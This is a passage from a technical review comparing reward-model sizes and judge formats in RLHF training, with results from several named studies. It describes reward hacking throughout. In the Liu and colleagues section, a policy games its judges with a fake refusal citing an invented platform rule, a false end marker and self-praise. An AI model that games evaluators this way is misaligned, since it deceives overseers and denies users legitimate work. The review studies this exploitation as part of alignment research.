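In the creative writing experiment described earlier, Raychev and colleagues trained policies with online DPO and used the 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. When a thinking judge with 4 billion parameters provided the preferences, the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, peaked around step 130. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and smaller ones peaked near the end of training, after about 460 steps. The earlier peaks of the larger policies look like the faster exploitation that OpenAI's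 researchers had expected but did not find. But OpenAI's researchers measured KL distance, while Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, so the 8-billion-parameter policy may have moved further in each step. When an answer-only judge with 4 billion parameters provided the preferences, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until step 450.

The same experiment included five strengths of the KL penalty with an answer-only judge. The weakest penalty produced the best policy according to the gold judge, at 1,122 Elo points compared with 357 for the strongest. (A 400-point lead means winning about ten of eleven comparisons.) This is compatible with the OpenAI result if the penalty mainly slows optimization and these runs ended before their gold scores peaked. The judge's size also affected the results, even when the judge was larger than the policy.

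### What a synthetic gold reward cannot show

In the OpenAI experiment, the gold reward model was correct by definition. The results therefore show how a proxy diverges from another reward model, but leave out the gold model's own errors about human preferences. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. The labels rewarded the wrong behavior, so a proxy that predicted them perfectly would have rewarded it too.

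Two features of the design probably make the proxies look better than they would in practice. The gold and proxy models had the same architecture and similar pretraining, so they may have made similar mistakes. The labels also had no noise, while people often disagree. But a gold model can give unreliable scores to unusual responses, so some of the measured decline may reflect changes that people would not mind.

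A gold model can miss problems that a person would easily notice. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, when the policy's gold rating was highest, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The gold judge compared stories in pairs, so it couldn't measure how repetitive the policy had become. It also preferred policies trained with answer-only judges to those trained with thinking judges. A different judge, with 235 billion parameters, did not clearly confirm this preference, choosing stories from the first group in 42 of 80 comparisons.

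Anthropic's researchers checked reward model scores against people's choices by having crowdworkers compare versions of the assistant from different stages of training. The assistant improved, but much less than the scores predicted. Much of the difference arose because the researchers had calculated the scores on a fixed set of prompts, while the crowdworkers wrote their own. When the reward model scored the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions were closer to their choices but still overestimated the improvement.

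## Training results with larger, smaller and generative reward models

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train every policy, including the largest, which had 175 billion. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for PPO's critic, which they initialized from the reward model. It would also have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward model trained equally strong policies.

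GRPO doesn't use a critic, so the only remaining drawback of a large reward model there is the compute it needs. Several groups have since tested how much a larger or more elaborate reward model helps.

### 9 or 32 billion parameters

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained scalar reward models with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same data. The reward models learned to predict whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct, and they learned from comparisons for chat. The researchers then trained a GLM4 policy with 9 billion parameters with each reward model. The table shows the policy's average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, which was 50.7 before training.

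| Responses per prompt | Algorithm | 9-billion reward model | 32-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | PPO | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 4 | GRPO | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| 16 | PPO | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| 16 | GRPO | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model added 1.2 to 1.6 points with four responses per prompt, but only 0.6 to 0.8 points with 16. Its advantage was most consistent on mathematics, science and programming. One policy trained with it scored two points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than it had before training.

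On AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of open-ended requests, policies trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one overfitted noise in the preference labels. This is possible, since a larger model can memorize more of its training data, but they did not test it. AlignBench is also scored by a language model, whose judgments may have been closer to the smaller reward model's. Earlier results showed that size improves accuracy less on matters of taste than on correctness, which would explain a small gain from the larger model but not a loss.

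Hou and colleagues improved reasoning results far more by using the reward model to pick the best of several responses than by training the policy on the same number of responses. The reward model was therefore not the only limit on performance, because it could identify good answers that the policy did not learn to produce reliably.

Larger policies also gained less. Training with the 32-billion-parameter reward model raised scores on reasoning tasks by 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter policy and by 1.9 points for a 200-billion-parameter policy. A stronger policy has less room to improve, and a reward model much smaller than the policy may miss the policy's remaining mistakes. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

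### 7 to 72 billion parameters

Nvidia tested a wider range of sizes for *Nemotron-Cascade*. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters as scalar reward models, using 82,000 comparisons. The reward models' RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 to 95.2. Nvidia then trained the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning policy against each one.

The policy trained with the largest reward model scored highest on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. This correction greatly changed the score of the policy trained with the smallest reward model, because that policy had raised its reward partly by writing longer responses. Response length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter reward model.

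The policy trained with the largest reward model also scored about 3 points higher on AIME 2025 than the one trained with the smallest. The exam has 30 problems, so this is about one more correct answer per attempt. On programming benchmarks, the choice of reward model changed results by less than 1 point.

The reward model's effect on mathematics is surprising because Nvidia's recipe for this stage excluded mathematics and competitive programming prompts, and the reward model scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. In the main training runs, which used the 72-billion-parameter reward model, this stage raised AIME 2025 scores by 2 to 4 points for policies with 8 billion parameters. The researchers think scores rose because the policies learned to repeat themselves less. A reward model that favors long answers might weaken that effect, which could explain the 3-point difference.

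Training with the smallest reward model was also fragile, remaining stable for only 350 steps with a KL penalty alone. Two changes extended this to 950 steps. The first averaged the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so that long responses did not count for more than short ones. The second squeezed normalized rewards into a range from −1 to 1 to limit the effect of outliers. The policy's Arena-Hard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained stably without the KL penalty or either change. It scored 91.0, compared with 90.0 when all three were used. The two tests used different policies, so they don't isolate the effect of reward model size, but they suggest that a small reward model requires more tuning.

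### When size does not predict the result

These experiments compared reward models with the same kind of pretraining. When Dou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy against reward models from different developers, a reward model's size was a poor predictor of the training results. Their own method, POLAR, gives the reward model a good reference response for every prompt.

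| Reward model | Parameters | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 23.7 | 42.3 |
| InternLM2 | 7 billion | 48.6 | 45.3 |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 51.7 | 37.3 |
| Skywork | 8 billion | 50.0 | 39.8 |
| Skywork | 27 billion | 50.6 | 39.2 |
| WorldPM | 72 billion | 41.2 | 38.8 |
| POLAR | 1.8 billion | 50.2 | 52.6 |
| POLAR | 7 billion | 72.3 | 62.0 |

The largest reward model produced the smallest improvement on AlpacaEval, and four of the seven reward models lowered the policy's Arena-Hard score. POLAR was the only family in which the larger model did clearly better on both benchmarks. The POLAR models were trained with the same method, while the published InternLM2 and Skywork models may differ in more than size.

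Suitable training data can also make up for size when a reward model selects examples to imitate. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reward models that score each step of a solution to choose 1,000 of 59,000 reasoning examples, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on each selection. The fine-tuned model solved 77.0% of problems in a mathematics benchmark when a 72-billion-parameter reward model chose the examples, and 73.2% when a 7-billion-parameter version did. But both reward models had learned from polished solutions, not from the meandering reasoning they were scoring here. Zou and colleagues trained another 7-billion-parameter reward model on such reasoning, and it selected better examples than the 72-billion-parameter one.

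### Judges that check an answer against a reference

Larger reward models bring the most regular gains on a simpler task. In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer questions about images and to zoom in when necessary. A text-only Qwen2.5 model and some fixed rules decided whether each answer meant the same as the known correct one. The researchers did not train these judges. V* tests whether a model can find small details in large images, and HRBench-4K uses high-resolution images.

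| Judge | V* | HRBench-4K |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| 7 billion parameters | 80.1 | 73.1 |
| 14 billion parameters | 85.9 | 75.1 |
| 32 billion parameters | 88.0 | 76.0 |
| 72 billion parameters | 90.1 | 76.9 |

Each larger judge produced a better policy, although doubling the judge from 7 to 14 billion parameters improved the policy more than doubling it again. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to noisier rewards from the smaller judges. The benchmark has correct answers, so the larger judge's advantage cannot come merely from sharing biases with a model that scored the policy.

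Larger reward models also gave better results in two smaller tests. In *PromptEcho* (2026), an image generator improved more with a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model as its reward model than with an 8-billion-parameter one. Its net advantage in win rate was 26.8 points with the larger model and 18.3 with the smaller, and training with the larger model also gave better results on three of four public measures. In *rePIRL* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter policy did worse at mathematics when the researchers used a reward model half the size of the original.

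### Answer-only and thinking judges for creative writing

Judging stories is much less clear-cut. Raychev and colleagues used only Qwen3 models in the creative writing experiment described earlier. They trained the 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories. They then used its labels for about 22,000 other pairs to train an answer-only judge and a thinking judge at each of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

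The smaller judges then provided the rewards for policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At each step of online DPO, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared each pair in both orders. Every 10 steps, the researchers saved some of the policy's stories. The gold judge compared stories from different policies and stages of training, and the researchers used its verdicts to calculate Elo ratings.

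The thinking judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but the answer-only judges trained higher-rated policies in seven of eight matched settings. The table shows how far the answer-only judge's policy led at its highest rating. Negative numbers mean the thinking judge's policy was ahead.

| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Answer-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
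| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, which means the gold judge would prefer the answer-only judge's policy in about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but the intervals measure only how much the ratings depend on which comparisons the researchers collected. Each setting had one training run, so a second run might have given a different lead.

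Policies trained with thinking judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501. This is the same overoptimization that appears in OpenAI's earlier curves.

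Larger judges helped, even when they were larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only judges, the average of the five highest gold ratings was 1,467 for a judge of the same size, 1,513 for an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,630 for a 14-billion-parameter judge. With thinking judges, the average peaked at 1,488 with 8 billion parameters and fell to 1,437 with 14 billion. In a formula that Raychev and colleagues fitted to all 16 runs, doubling an answer-only judge's size added 136 points and doubling the policy's size added 176. With thinking judges, the two gains were 116 and 119. With so few runs, the formula may not hold for larger models.

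Training a judge for longer did not always produce a stronger policy either. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge at several points in training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of fixed pairs and the version from step 300 on 82.3%, but the earlier version produced the stronger policy. In the last 50 steps, the judge may have learned patterns that work on Reddit stories but fail on stories written by a policy. Random differences between single runs could also explain the reversal between these two neighboring versions.

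### How much the creative writing result can show

Training could explain the thinking judges' weakness. They learned through GRPO, with no check on their reasoning, while the answer-only judges learned from supervised verdicts.

Raychev and colleagues avoided this problem in another comparison in the same study, which used 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judges they had not trained, so only the format differed. The thinking judge's policy peaked at 542 points, compared with 476 for the answer-only judge's policy. With trained judges, the order reversed, with 961 for the answer-only judge and 803 for the thinking judge. This is only one setting, but it suggests that reasoning itself was not why the trained thinking judges produced weaker policies.

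Another concern is that the gold judge was itself answer-only. If it shares the other answer-only judges' errors about stories unlike those on Reddit, a policy can exploit those errors and still get a high gold rating. Raychev and colleagues mention the related possibility that trained judges revert to their original models' preferences on unfamiliar stories. They suggest testing this by comparing the gold judge with its untrained version on early and late stories from the policies.

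They did check some results with another judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It compared stories from the highest-rated version of each policy and preferred those from policies trained with answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases. It preferred them in 17 of 40 cases when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The gold ratings imply a much larger advantage, since leads of 135 and 269 points correspond to winning 68% and 82% of comparisons, or about 60 of 80 in total. The 95% interval for the second judge's preference runs from 42% to 63%, which is consistent with a modest advantage but not with one that large.

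Highly rated policies could also produce repetitive writing. One policy trained with an answer-only judge began 94% of its stories with the same line, and its stories repeated lines more often than those of the policy trained with the corresponding thinking judge.

### Training with a thinking gold judge

In a study at Meta, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before answering. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict the gold judge's scores, from 0 to 9, for responses to general requests. They then used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

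Every policy trained with an answer-only judge eventually lost gold score while its training reward approached the maximum. Larger answer-only judges raised the peak gold score and delayed its decline, but neither a KL penalty nor even the 14-billion-parameter judge prevented the decline. With thinking judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

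The judges' agreement with the gold judge on fixed data (Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100) did not predict these outcomes.

| Judge | Training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14 billion | Gold scores | 87.8 | Falls |
| Answer-only, 14 billion | Gold scores, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Falls |
| Thinking, 4 billion | Reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Falls |
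| Thinking, 8 billion | Reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Falls |
| Thinking, 4 billion | Gold judge's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| Thinking, 8 billion | Gold judge's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

Only judges that were trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning produced policies with lasting gains. A 1.7-billion-parameter thinking judge trained the same way was too weak, and the policies trained with it got worse, though less so than those trained with the answer-only judge of that size.

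But the gains came from tricking the gold judge. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge and found the same trick in all of them. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the policy produced a refusal claiming that the platform's rules forbade it, followed by a false end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule against exactly this kind of essay. The gold judge treated the invented rule as valid and gave the response the highest score. Changing the judge's instructions to warn against such tricks did not help.

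The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 chose this policy's responses over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. Policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

The thinking judges therefore trained policies that scored better but were useless to the person asking. Liu and colleagues conclude that thinking judges are effective because they have access to the gold judge's reasoning. But the smaller judges may also have learned the gold judge's blind spots by imitating this reasoning. A policy that exploits a shared blind spot gets a high score from both judges. Policies trained with answer-only judges exploited errors in those judges that the gold judge did not share, so their gold scores fell.

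The two studies may disagree because each gold judge misses the same flaws as the training judges that did best under it. Answer-only training judges did best under an answer-only gold judge in one study, and training judges that had copied a thinking gold judge's reasoning did best under that judge in the other. A shared format can't be the whole explanation, since thinking judges trained only with reinforcement learning failed under a thinking gold judge. Neither study had people compare the final policies, so neither shows which kind of judge leads to responses that people prefer.

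### Results with other references

Studies without a gold judge are more informative about thinking judges, but they cover narrower tasks. *StepWiser* (2025) trained a judge to reason about each step of a solution, using labels based on how often attempts continuing from that step succeeded. The judge provided better training rewards than existing methods, and both the reasoning and the reinforcement learning contributed. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning improves accuracy mainly where a judge can work out the answer.

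*SHE* (2025) compared a scalar and a generative reward model in the same pipeline for training a policy to judge whether products match a search query. On 13,000 test cases, the policy's macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights all categories equally, was 77.0 with neither reward model, 77.3 with the scalar one and 77.7 with the generative one. The 0.4-point difference between the two reward models is too small to mean much without repeated runs.

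The reference answer a generative reward model is given may matter more than the model's format. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies with about 25 and 150 billion parameters at ByteDance. For reasoning tasks, their generative reward model compared each response with a known correct answer. For other tasks, it compared each response with the best of several from an earlier version of the policy, chosen by a scalar reward model. The policies exploited the generative reward model less when it had a correct answer, and they exploited programs that checked answers least.

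On newly collected prompts, the judge rated about 90% of the policy's responses above the reference. The researchers read the responses and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference, and that responses with higher scores tended to show more severe exploitation.

### The experiments side by side

The reference in this table is whatever decided how good the trained policy was. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

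| Study | Reward models | Policy and task | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Scalar, 9 and 32 | 9, reasoning and chat | Correct answers; AI judge for chat | Larger better on reasoning, smaller better on chat |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | Scalar, 7 to 72 | 7, general requests | AI judge; correct answers | Largest best, with more stable response length |
| Dou and colleagues | Several families, 1.8 to 72 | 8, general requests | AI judges | No order by size across families |
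| Ma and colleagues | Untrained judges with an answer key, 7 to 72 | 7, questions about images | Correct answers | Better at every size |
| *PromptEcho* | Vision-language, 8 and 32 | Image generator | Image benchmarks | Larger better on most measures |
| Raychev and colleagues | Answer-only and thinking, 0.6 to 14 | 0.6 to 8, stories | Answer-only gold judge | Answer-only better in seven of eight settings |
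| Liu and colleagues | Answer-only and thinking, 1.7 to 14 | 4 to 8, general requests | Thinking gold judge | Thinking scored higher, by deceiving the judge |
| *SHE* | Scalar and generative | Search relevance | Labeled data | Generative better by 0.35 points |

The strongest evidence for using a larger reward model comes from experiments that keep its pretraining and data the same and test the policy on questions with correct answers. The effect of the reward model's format is much less certain, because the two most detailed experiments both rely on gold judges that may make the same errors as the reward models.

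### A larger judge, more responses or more data

A scalar reward model only has to read each response, whereas the policy has to write it and learn from it. The results of Hou and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the costs. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. With GRPO, a policy with 9 billion parameters therefore needs $(2+6)\times9=72$ billion operations per token, and the reference model for the KL penalty needs another 18 billion. Adding a reward model gives

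$$90+2\times9=108 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 90+2\times32=154$$

billion operations. The 32-billion-parameter reward model increases the total by 43%, and it added 1.6 points with four responses per prompt. Keeping the smaller reward model and sampling 16 responses instead quadruples the computation, and it added 1.1 points. In practice, writing text uses hardware less efficiently than reading it, which makes the larger reward model look even cheaper by comparison. It does need more memory, and the calculation leaves out the cost of training it.

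Nvidia's 7-billion-parameter policy trained without a reference model in the standard recipe, and the reward model processed only the policy's final answer, not its reasoning. If the final answer is a tenth of the text, then by the same estimate, replacing a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one would increase the computation by about 23%. If the reward model also processed the reasoning, the computation would nearly triple.

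A thinking judge takes much more compute because it has to generate its reasoning. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the thinking judge, for about 120 hours. Their 8-billion-parameter judge generated an average of 982 tokens per response. Versions trained to generate about 200 or 43 tokens used less compute, but the policies trained with them did not reach the same gold scores. Comparing every pair of responses in a group made training take about six times as long as scoring each response separately.

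Comparing neighbors in a circle, as Nvidia did, avoids most of that increase. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) uses a version with 16 judgements for 16 responses. Each response comes first in one comparison and second in the other, so a constant position bias cancels out and no pair has to be judged twice. Training with this judge raised the policy's score on a programming benchmark by 13.2 points, but no run used all 120 pairs, so it is unclear whether making fewer comparisons reduced quality.

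Adding more prompts for the policy seems to help little beyond a certain point. Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts and found that performance rose quickly at first and then levelled off, although the reward kept rising. Shen and colleagues saw no improvement from increasing the number of prompts from one million to six million, but choosing prompts helped more. They kept the tenth of the new prompts on which the policy's responses scored lowest, since those were less prone to exploitation, and started training with programming and mathematics. Together, these changes raised the overall score by 1.1 points on their first test set.

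Adding training data for the reward model is more useful than making the model larger. On mathematics, Hou and colleagues found that the reward model selected better solutions as they added training questions, and that new questions helped more than extra solutions to the same ones. In Anthropic's earlier measurements on helpfulness, doubling the number of comparisons improved accuracy as much as making the reward model 4.4 times larger. Human comparisons are expensive, though, while a larger reward model can learn from the comparisons a developer already has.

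A larger reward model also adds cost only during training, while a larger policy costs more to run every time someone uses it. In the creative writing experiment, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge had a gold rating of 1,630, compared with 1,645 for an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge. If people's preferences matched the gold judge's, the larger judge would let a developer deploy a policy half the size with almost no loss of quality.
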